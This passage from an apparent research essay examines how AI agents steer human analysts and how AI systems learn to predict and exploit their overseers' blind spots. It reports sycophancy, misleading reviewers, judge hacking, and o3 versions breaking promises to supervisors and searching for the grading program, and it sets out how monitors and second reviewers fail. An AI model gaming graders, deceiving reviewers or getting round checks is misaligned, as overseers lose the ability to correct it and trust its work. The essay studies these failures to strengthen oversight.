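The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The earlier choices mattered because the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and each choice could move the estimate by several points, as reported in 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). If output per hectare has risen by 5% and output per unit of cost by 2%, the choice of measure practically determines the recommendation. A supervisor who checks only whether the conclusion follows from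 the analysis would find nothing wrong.

The same coin flips show that overseers are both predictable and steerable. The forecast relied on the agent's preference, which whoever runs the agent can set, unlike an analyst's experience. Because a coin flip decided that preference regardless of the analyst's skill or opinions, the preference must have caused the difference in choices. The forecast used no information about individuals, so it would have been the same for any two analysts with the same flips. It therefore supports the idea of a shared weakness but doesn't show that a model can tell analysts apart.

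An agent can push people in one direction even if nobody intends it to. Without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, as KIberblick reports. Suppose two analysts work on the same problem separately, and each follows this agent 86% of the time. They will agree on about 76% of the choices, even if their own preferences are completely random. Their manager may think that the second analyst has confirmed the first one's work. (An agent with no instructions to take a side might argue less hard, and then the overlap would be smaller.)

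Asking the analysts would not have revealed the influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Slightly more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six analysts guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected the coin flips.

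People also fail to notice what influences their judgment when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices of houses. The asking price influenced experienced estate agents' valuations as much as it did students'. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents denied it.

#### What the trial leaves open

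The agent had instructions to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 77% of the decisions, it also stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet, which would have made them easier to persuade than if they had already decided.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and presumably in only about 7% when it agreed, since the effect of the agent's preference on switching was 53 points. This is the most worrying result for oversight, but it may rest on a few dozen cases, because there were only 200 choices and the agent spoke first in most of them. Some analysts may also have switched because the agent made a good argument.

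The trial used a single task with synthetic data. About 90% of the participants rated themselves proficient or expert in data analysis, but they were new to farming. A real cooperative's board members might have had firmer views about what to measure. Another 11 people chose to work without AI, so the 50 participants may have been unusually willing to trust an agent. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they had results but after the first 17 participants had started.

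### Forecasting one person's mistake

Forecasts of errors also need a baseline for comparison. AI agents often ask users for permission before they act, and users approve 93% of these requests, a figure that the newsletter writer mvidmar traced to an Anthropic engineering post. A program that always predicts "approve" would be right 93% of the time but would miss every refusal.

The best evidence that individual mistakes are predictable comes from chess, where a strong engine can identify the bad moves. Much of this evidence predates today's language models. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a neural network trained to predict people's moves rather than to win. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million online games between players of similar strength, and compared them with Stockfish, a traditional engine, and Leela, which learned by playing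 against itself.

| Program | Highest share of human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia | 52.9% |
| Leela | 46.0% |
| Stockfish | 41.1% |

All three programs play chess, so the baseline is serious. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did, but every program was worse at predicting bad moves than good ones. Good moves are often obvious, such as recapturing a piece, while players can go wrong in many ways.

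The researchers then trained a network to predict something simpler, whether the player's next move would be a blunder. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network saw the board and, in one version, information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. The test contained nine million blunders and nine million other moves, so guessing would be right half the time. The network was more accurate than guessing and simpler statistical methods.

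This equal mix makes a forecast look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a program flags 70% of mistakes and 30% of correct decisions. With an equal mix, 70% of its warnings are correct. If only one decision in ten is a mistake, it gives 7 correct warnings and 27 false ones per 100 decisions, so about a fifth of its warnings are correct. If 3% of approvals are mistakes, roughly the rate in the earlier example with 930 approved outputs, only 7% of its warnings are correct.

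#### Mistakes that are typical of one player

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) adapted Maia to individual players. The personal models predicted a player's moves better than the general model did, from the best moves to the largest blunders.

The study also proposes training players on positions where their own model considers a blunder likely and the general model considers it unlikely. The player makes such mistakes predictably, but others at the same level usually avoid them, so practice can probably fix them. The study tested the predictions, but not whether players improve. The equivalent in oversight would be time-zone bugs that one reviewer keeps missing but her colleagues catch.

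Later models are more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with a single model for all skill levels. Its advantage over the version of Maia trained on the strongest players was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves, although it still predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a further improvement of 25%.

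Chess is unusually well suited to predicting human errors, because people play thousands of games online and an engine can grade every move. An employer has far fewer graded decisions, since it rarely learns which approvals were wrong. Chess players also normally look at the board, whereas a reviewer may miss a flaw because she never opened the file, so a model of reviewers would need data on attention as well as skill.

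#### Doctors and programmers

Studies of doctors and programmers mostly show patterns in their errors. The Transmitter describes research in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a program that marks suspicious areas. With the program, the six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers. If this is typical, a hospital should not give everyone the same help. But the result comes from only six readers, and it doesn't predict which cancer a particular reader will miss.

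Saarland University (2025) reports that programmers in one study were less critical of code if it came from an AI. A company could use this finding to decide which kind of code needs more checks, but not to identify a particular faulty change that a programmer is about to approve.

### Changing what reviewers do

A real pattern of errors can still be hard to correct. Warnings are easy to give, but The Transmitter reports that warning people about a biased AI did not help them avoid its effects. People may be unable to tell which of their judgements the AI has changed, which would explain this result. A warning about a specific line of code might work better, because the reviewer could check that line.

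Another option is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance, and KIberblick advises people to write down which way they lean before they ask an agent. This protection is limited, though, since some analysts in the coin-flip trial gave up a side they had already taken.

#### A better display

Reviewers may become faster without becoming more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser.

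In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once and could read the agent's steps and look at screenshots. Not counting attempts that ran out of time or failed technically, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

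The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps and the most with a summary of what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. In the coin-flip trial, too, each step was defensible and few people asked about the alternative.

The researchers then designed a new display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with this display. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, the display also left them 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

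With so few participants, the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate gain in accuracy. But the increase in confidence matters if companies use a reviewer's doubts to decide what needs a second look. The new display could then lead to fewer second looks where she has missed something.

#### Help from another AI

Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of AI assistance for people who check AI-written sentences for factual errors. When the assistant showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, people trusted it too much. When it showed only search results and quotes, they became more accurate where the assistant was right and no less accurate where it was wrong.

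This result comes from sentences on which the assistant was unsure. The form of help that worked best on these sentences was not the one that worked best on the whole set, so a company can't assume that a tool that works well on ordinary cases also suits hard ones. It also has to keep testing the tool because, as the raters gained practice, the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

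Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. A trial should therefore check whether the human improves on the AI's decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) does this by comparing clinicians' decisions with a simulation in which they always follow the AI's advice.

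#### When a trial changes the reviewers

Whether people act on a forecast may depend on how often they see one. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, study a trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw a computer's risk score for every second defendant before deciding whether to detain them. They define the judge's responsiveness $J$ as the probability that she follows the score if it contradicts her own view. In one of their models,

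$$J_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{i}\sum_{m=1}^{i} Z_m > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Z_m$ is 1 if case $m$ came with a score and 0 if it didn't. The judge follows the scores only if more than a fraction $\tau$ of her cases so far came with one.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.6. Once the trial is under way, about half of her cases have come with a score, so she ignores the scores and the trial finds practically no effect. If the court then provides a score in every case, she always follows it. The trial's estimate of the policy's effect would therefore be wrong, even though the court randomised the cases correctly.

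Two other models in the paper are even more relevant to warnings about errors. In one, the judge responds less as the share of high-risk scores rises, because she has limited capacity to act on them. In the other, she responds less as she sees the program make more mistakes. Raji and Liu explored these models with proofs and simulations, so the results show only how judges could behave. But they cite research in which even a few bad sepsis predictions made clinicians pay less attention to the alarms.

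A reviewer will probably also start to ignore warnings if four out of five are false. This is another reason to use weak forecasts to choose which outputs a second reviewer checks, without alerting the first.

### From forecast to fewer errors

None of these studies shows that fewer mistakes get through when a model forecasts a particular reviewer's mistakes and someone acts on the forecasts. The personal chess models forecast mistakes but weren't used to prevent them. Microsoft's new display was meant to prevent mistakes, but it was the same for everyone and didn't clearly reduce them.

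Jain and colleagues came closest to predicting and preventing overseers' errors. They gave people the sentences on which an AI rater was unsure, which raised accuracy, but their method predicted the AI's errors rather than the people's.

A company could test the missing part with its own reviewers. It would plant flaws in their queues, train a model on the ones they miss, and then plant new ones. It would then have some approvals reviewed again, half of them flagged by the model as risky and half picked at random. Suppose 3% of the random approvals contain a missed flaw, compared with 6% of the flagged ones, which is about the difference a correlation of 0.2 would produce. The company would need roughly 750 second reviews in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A large software company could probably do this within weeks.

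To find out whether a model of each individual is worth having, the company should add a third group, in which a model of the average reviewer picks the approvals. If this works just as well, the company does not need to profile anyone.

### Being profiled at work

A model that predicts an overseer's mistakes contains a description of her weaknesses, and her employer usually owns it. She may reasonably worry that it will affect her pay or her job. Ranking people by their recorded errors can also be unfair. Suppose 100 equally good reviewers each miss 10% of flaws, and the employer plants 20 flaws in every queue. By luck alone, about 13 of the reviewers will miss four or more, so their recorded error rates will be at least twice their true rate.

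Reviewers would also change how they work. If only missed flaws count against a reviewer, she can make her record look better by rejecting anything doubtful, which slows everyone else down. The model would then learn from decisions she made partly with the model in mind.

The data used to predict overseers' errors may go beyond their work. Kern and Kreuter's *Bias in the Loop* studied how 2,784 people evaluate AI suggestions, and some had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week before. Such a survey is harmless with volunteers, but employees may feel unable to refuse it, and they have little reason to answer honestly if the answers decide how closely their employer watches them. If sceptics of AI were checked less, for example, many employees would claim to be sceptical.

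A profile can also attribute an error solely to the overseer when the agent's design is partly at fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, even though the design of AI agents makes oversight harder and long use of them erodes the skills it requires. If a reviewer misses a flaw on page 40 of an agent's log, her profile will record the miss as her error, even though a shorter log might have prevented it.

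Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn about oversight that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They divide oversight into layers. Some people check individual outputs as they arrive, while developers look for patterns across many tasks and change the system.

An employer could divide the forecasts in a similar way. Each reviewer would see the forecasts about herself, and developers would see only totals, such as the share of all reviewers who miss a certain kind of bug. They could fix the display or shorten the queue without knowing who missed what. This loses little if reviewers mostly make the same errors. If their errors differ, someone has to compare named reviewers to decide who should check which code, and the reviewers will want a say in how else that person may use the comparison.

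## When an AI system models its own overseer

An AI system may also learn to predict the mistakes of the people who review its work. It doesn't need their employer's files to do this, because their reactions to its work contain much of the same information.

In the earlier example, a reviewer approved 930 outputs, 30 of them flawed, and her employer used a ranking to decide which 100 to check again. The system can use the same ranking to predict which flawed outputs she will approve. Its task may even be easier than the employer's, because the employer also has to estimate how likely each output is to be flawed, while the system may already know.

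A system can also come to exploit its overseer's blind spots without forecasting anything. Suppose the system has 100 flaws, of which 75 are obvious and 25 are subtle, and she catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Training penalises the system for the flaws she catches, and the table assumes that this removes them. The last row also assumes that a third of the removed obvious flaws come back as subtle ones.

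| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Flaws she catches | Flaws she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75 | 25 | 70 | 30 |
| Training fixes flaws | 7.5 | 22.5 | 9 | 21 |
| Training fixes some and hides others | 7.5 | 45 | 11 | 41 |

If training only fixes flaws, she misses fewer in total, but 70% of the remaining flaws get past her instead of 30%. If training also hides some flaws, she misses more than before. In both cases she catches far fewer flaws than before, and may conclude that the system has become much more reliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts the same pattern for AI research agents, whose remaining errors would mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Many of these agents' current errors are fairly easy to spot.

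### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder version of the problem, in which developers ask the system directly whether something is wrong. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others only make it look safe on camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent what really happens in the vault.

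The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. The reporter could become a "direct translator", which puts the information in the predictor's calculations into words, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

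| What happens | What the overseer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | No | No |
| It is gone, but the video still shows it | It is there | No | Yes |

The human simulator is a model of what the overseer believes. Lang and Forré want developers to use such a model to correct the overseer's ratings, but here the AI system uses it to match them.

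The training data can't tell the two reporters apart wherever the overseer is right. If $t(x)$ is the true answer to question $x$ and $h(x)$ is the overseer's answer, the developers can only train on $h(x)$, so the reporters' error rates in training are

$$\text{translator: } P(t(x) \neq h(x)) \qquad \text{simulator: } P(h(x) \neq h(x)) = 0$$

If the overseer labels all 1,000 training cases correctly, both reporters get a perfect score. If she gets 30 wrong, the translator is marked wrong on those 30 and the simulator on none, so training favours the simulator. More careful labelling can at best make their scores equal.

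This argument doesn't show that training will produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural solution, since the predictor already understands the situation. They worry that nothing in the data guarantees that training will find it.

One proposal for discouraging human simulators was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is there or only appears to be. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that varies its answers at random among the possibilities that fit the video. It gets the reward without revealing what happened. Friedl and four co-authors (2026) have since given the problem a precise mathematical definition.

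### From reward models to sycophancy

Ordinary training already optimises AI systems against a predictor of human choice, the reward model. For a prompt $x$, this training pushes the system towards

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \; r(x, y)$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$. The rail company used the same kind of search to choose a message for Maria, with her purchase as the target instead of a rater's approval.

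Sycophancy can follow from even a weak preference among raters. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and in 60% of comparisons raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will score the agreeable answer about 0.41 higher, since 1 / (1 + exp(−0.41)) is 0.60. A system that always picks the answer with the highest score will then agree with the user every time, although raters preferred the correction in 40% of comparisons.

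If people would reject the resulting outputs, exploiting a reward model does limited harm. The danger is that the reward model has learned weaknesses that people really have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing a model's actual correctness with the approval of real people. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

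"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" tested small language models before and after training them to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but barely changed correctness. With a general reward model, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Some models had learned to invent supporting evidence.

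These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that it cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. The model being trained couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so training could only reward it for sounding convincing.

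When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with people, so they haven't shown that the effect never occurs. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But the 2024 figures illustrate what happens when neither the system nor its judge has enough information, and they are a poor guide to how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

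#### AI judges

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example in which a weak judge accepted a fluent answer of 1,550 to a school arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 12,000.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding a plausible explanation to wrong answers reduced how often 14 AI judges rejected them by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Explanations written to persuade had almost the same effect, at 12.5 points. A system can therefore mislead a judge without modeling it, much as the agent in the coin-flip trial influenced analysts it had no profile of. Two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often when they saw explanations.

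### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that training makes systems pay attention to whatever scores them. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, usually a program.

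Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically as long as the two want the same thing. Simply telling a model that they disagree doesn't work well either, since it may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They made two copies of it and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain feature $f$, such as double quotation marks in code, and OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

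$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy's work has feature $f$, $G$ is the grader's preference, $D$ is the leadership's, and $\neg f$ means the alternative. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what others want. When they described only the grader's preference, models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it, so following it was not evidence of reward-seeking. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. It identified the right target in most cases, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

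One experiment compared versions of o3 saved at four stages of a single training run that did not include safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. The models' preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

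In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise, even when documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. If its honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it will behave well when nobody is grading.

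The trend was less clear on two of the four main coding tests, where some gaps barely changed. All of these versions also came from the middle of development, so the results may not apply to the models that OpenAI releases after safety training.

The experiment also doesn't show that o3 had a detailed model of any person, because believing that a grader likes double quotation marks is much simpler than knowing which security flaws a particular engineer overlooks. It does show that training can strengthen the habit of acting on beliefs about a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that its models represent their graders internally, even without mentioning them. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its score in training.

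### Would withholding data prevent this?

Skladany's proposal to keep research on human weaknesses out of training data would do little to stop a system from modelling its overseers. A human simulator learns from the overseers' answers, and a sycophantic chatbot learns from raters' choices. A laboratory can't withhold those answers and choices and still train on human feedback. Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to make models more reward-seeking because tracking the grader earns a high score in many different tasks.

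Withholding more specific information, such as who gave each piece of feedback, is more promising. To learn what one reviewer tends to miss, a system has to know which reactions are hers. If her employer assigns reviewers at random and removes their names from the feedback, the system can learn only the mistakes that many reviewers share.

A laboratory also has good reason to keep descriptions of its own checks out of training data. In the o3 experiment, documents about a grader changed behaviour on tasks that never mentioned them. But this protection is incomplete if the system can look for the information itself. Some versions of o3 searched for the grading program and read it.

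### The same model on both sides

An overseer who has the same model as the system can tell which flawed outputs a reviewer is most likely to approve. Suppose a reviewer approves 30% of flawed outputs on average, but 60% of those the model ranks as most likely to be approved. If all the system's flawed outputs come to be of this kind, the share she approves doubles. The overseer can respond by sending such outputs to a second reviewer. If he catches 44% of the flaws she missed, which is the share of planted errors that experts caught in EduPanel, 34% get past both reviewers, close to the original 30%. If he misses exactly the same flaws as she does, 60% still get through.

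The overseer also has to carry out the extra reviews, most of which cover sound outputs (85 of the top 100 in the earlier ranking).

The system can also improve its model more easily than the overseer can. A system trained on approval gets feedback on its predictions of approval after every rated output. The overseer's model has to predict mistaken approval, and no one can learn from a mistake until someone finds it.

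Two large experiments found that overseers struggle to use even information they already have. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Claude was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

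Nobody did know. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was better overall. When Claude suggested possible answers, the share of its mistakes that people corrected fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. (The researchers didn't assign people to the two conditions at random, so other differences may have contributed.)

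*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) reports a similar result with a weaker AI model. Combining the model's answers with human answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's confidence was about the same whether its answer was right or wrong, so that confidence was a poor guide to when to trust the human.

These methods relied mainly on confidence and didn't model each reviewer's habits, so a better predictor might gain more. But the AI models weren't trained to get past these particular reviewers. An equally good model seems more useful to a system trained for approval than to its overseer, unless the overseer has some other advantage.

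### What gives the overseer an advantage

One such advantage is knowing the right answer when the system doesn't know how the overseer found it. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. A reporter that copies the watchers' beliefs will be wrong whenever they were fooled, while a direct translator can still be right. Planting flaws in a reviewer's queue gives the overseer the same advantage.

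This works only up to the limits of human knowledge. A reporter could learn to simulate someone who considers every trick the operator might think of. It would then answer all the training cases correctly and fail only on tricks no human understands. *Confirmation bias* makes the related point that when simple oversight methods seemed to work in earlier experiments, it was probably partly because the overseers knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

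Checks that don't depend on anyone's approval are another advantage. For example, a program passes or fails a test regardless of how convincing its author's explanation is. The system may still learn to satisfy the tests used in training, so the overseer also needs tests that weren't used in training. For each task, Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing the two simplest tests but measured correctness with about 34.

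Debate between AI systems doesn't provide this kind of check, because it still ends with a judge's decision. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges could choose to explain their decisions. Of those who did so after hearing one debater use an argument designed to exploit a bias, 62% sided with that debater.

A second AI reviewer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) sets out the limits. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their errors don't tend to offset each other, then

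$$e_1 e_2 \le P(\text{both accept a false claim}) \le \min(e_1, e_2)$$

If one reviewer accepts 20% of false claims and another accepts 10%, between 2% and 10% of false claims will get past both. At 10%, the worse reviewer catches nothing that the better one misses. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated the confident errors of a specialised judging model 242 times, compared with about 127 expected if their errors were independent. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's errors overlapped less with those of AI models than two AI models' errors did with each other. That is a good reason to keep human reviewers even when they are no more accurate than an AI.

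Researchers can also examine what happens inside a system. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and hides this, so that others can practise finding such behaviour (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Success with planted faults may not carry over to faults that were not planted. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had been almost perfect at recognising a model with deliberately planted faults, and it did no better than chance on the errors of their own models.

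An overseer can lose these advantages by training the system on the results of the checks, because the system can then learn about them as it does any other grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising a model for bad behaviour may only update its beliefs about what gets rewarded, so that it behaves well wherever it expects that check. A laboratory therefore has to keep some checks out of training, even if training on them would quickly improve the system's scores.

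## Laws on profiling and manipulation

Lawmakers can restrict predictions about people or the use of those predictions, and the European Union does both. It bans a few predictions, such as using AI to forecast from someone's personality alone whether they will commit a crime. It allows most others under certain conditions, and separate laws limit their use in advertising, pricing and elections. American laws mostly regulate uses, and many of them cover only one state or city.

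### The AI Act's two bans on manipulation

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that the EU's main law on artificial intelligence prohibits, and two of them concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of the following are true:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
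3. These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The rail company's false midnight deadline meets the first four conditions. A program chose the message, the message was a lie, Maria couldn't make an informed decision without knowing that the price would stay the same, and the lie made people more likely to buy. But buying an annual pass she hardly uses is probably not significant harm, though taking out a ruinous loan sold by the same program probably would be.

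Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm as Article 5(1)(a), but it doesn't require deception. A lender whose AI system finds people in debt and pressures them into ruinous loans could break this rule even if everything it tells them is true. The rule doesn't list tiredness or loneliness, so the main legal risk under Article 5 for a seller who times a message for when a customer is exhausted is Article 5(1)(a).

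The Commission explained how it interprets both bans in guidelines published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, since only the courts can settle what the law means. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and personalisation alone does not make an advert manipulative. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24* calls the Commission's interpretation of the prohibited practices "notably broad".

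The ban on manipulative techniques applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. This matters because AI systems can learn to manipulate people from ordinary training. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' ratings, and it learned to encourage drug use among vulnerable users, although the training only rewarded approval. A company that released such a chatbot could not defend itself by saying it had only wanted satisfied customers. The ban could also cover a coding agent that learns to deceive the engineers who review its work, if the code they approve as a result causes serious harm.

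The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This exemption remains in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version of the law with its latest amendments marked. Dezfouli and colleagues could therefore still build their adversary, but a shop could not rely on this exemption to use it on customers.

#### Enforcement and amendments

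Both bans took effect in February 2025, and fines for breaking them can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. No fine for manipulation under the Act seems to have become public.

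The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July, amended the Act. It kept the two manipulation bans and added a ninth prohibition, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, which takes effect in December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* notes that the amendments also postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems. For the kinds of systems discussed below, these duties now start in December 2027.

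### Is significant harm too hard to prove?

Critics argue that the harm threshold makes the bans nearly unusable. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the conditions are cumulative, so a case fails if the authorities can't prove every one.

The rail company example shows why the last two conditions are difficult. Of every 100 people who see the false deadline, 60 buy the pass, compared with 45 of every 100 who see the best honest message. If the lie deterred nobody, it changed the decision of 15 of the 60 buyers, so the chance that any one buyer would not otherwise have bought the pass is 25%. The law in effect requires proof of a treatment effect on one person, which nobody can observe.

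The harm is also spread thinly. If each of those 15 people loses $200 on a pass they don't need, then at the same rate, 150,000 out of a million customers lose $30 million in total.

Defenders of the bans can reply that the authorities don't have to identify the 15 people. The Act also covers harm to groups, and requires only that significant harm be reasonably likely. Under the guidelines, the scale of the harm matters as well as its severity. If the company tested its messages on randomly chosen customers, its own records would show the effect of the lie.

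Consumer law also makes the AI Act less important in a case like this. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always illegal, including trying to get an immediate decision by falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time. A consumer authority doesn't have to prove that the lie changed anyone's mind or did significant harm.

The reply is convincing for shops, but consumer law doesn't cover political campaigns or employers, and it works poorly when a chatbot slowly changes what a user wants over a year. The harm threshold is the requirement most likely to defeat such a case, because there may be no single harmful decision to point to and no comparable group of users who talked with an honest version of the chatbot.

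### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to regulating choice models themselves. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict their preferences, behaviour or performance at work. A company that runs a choice model on an identified person is almost always profiling under this definition, even if it never acts on the result. The company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that her interests don't outweigh. It also has to tell her about the processing, and she can ask for a copy of her data.

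Other GDPR rules depend on what the company does with the profile. If the company uses it for direct marketing, the person can object at any time and the company must stop. Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as rejecting a loan application. A company may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

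In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. A firm such as millionways, which sells predictions for executive hiring, therefore can't assume that only its customers are responsible for decisions based on them.

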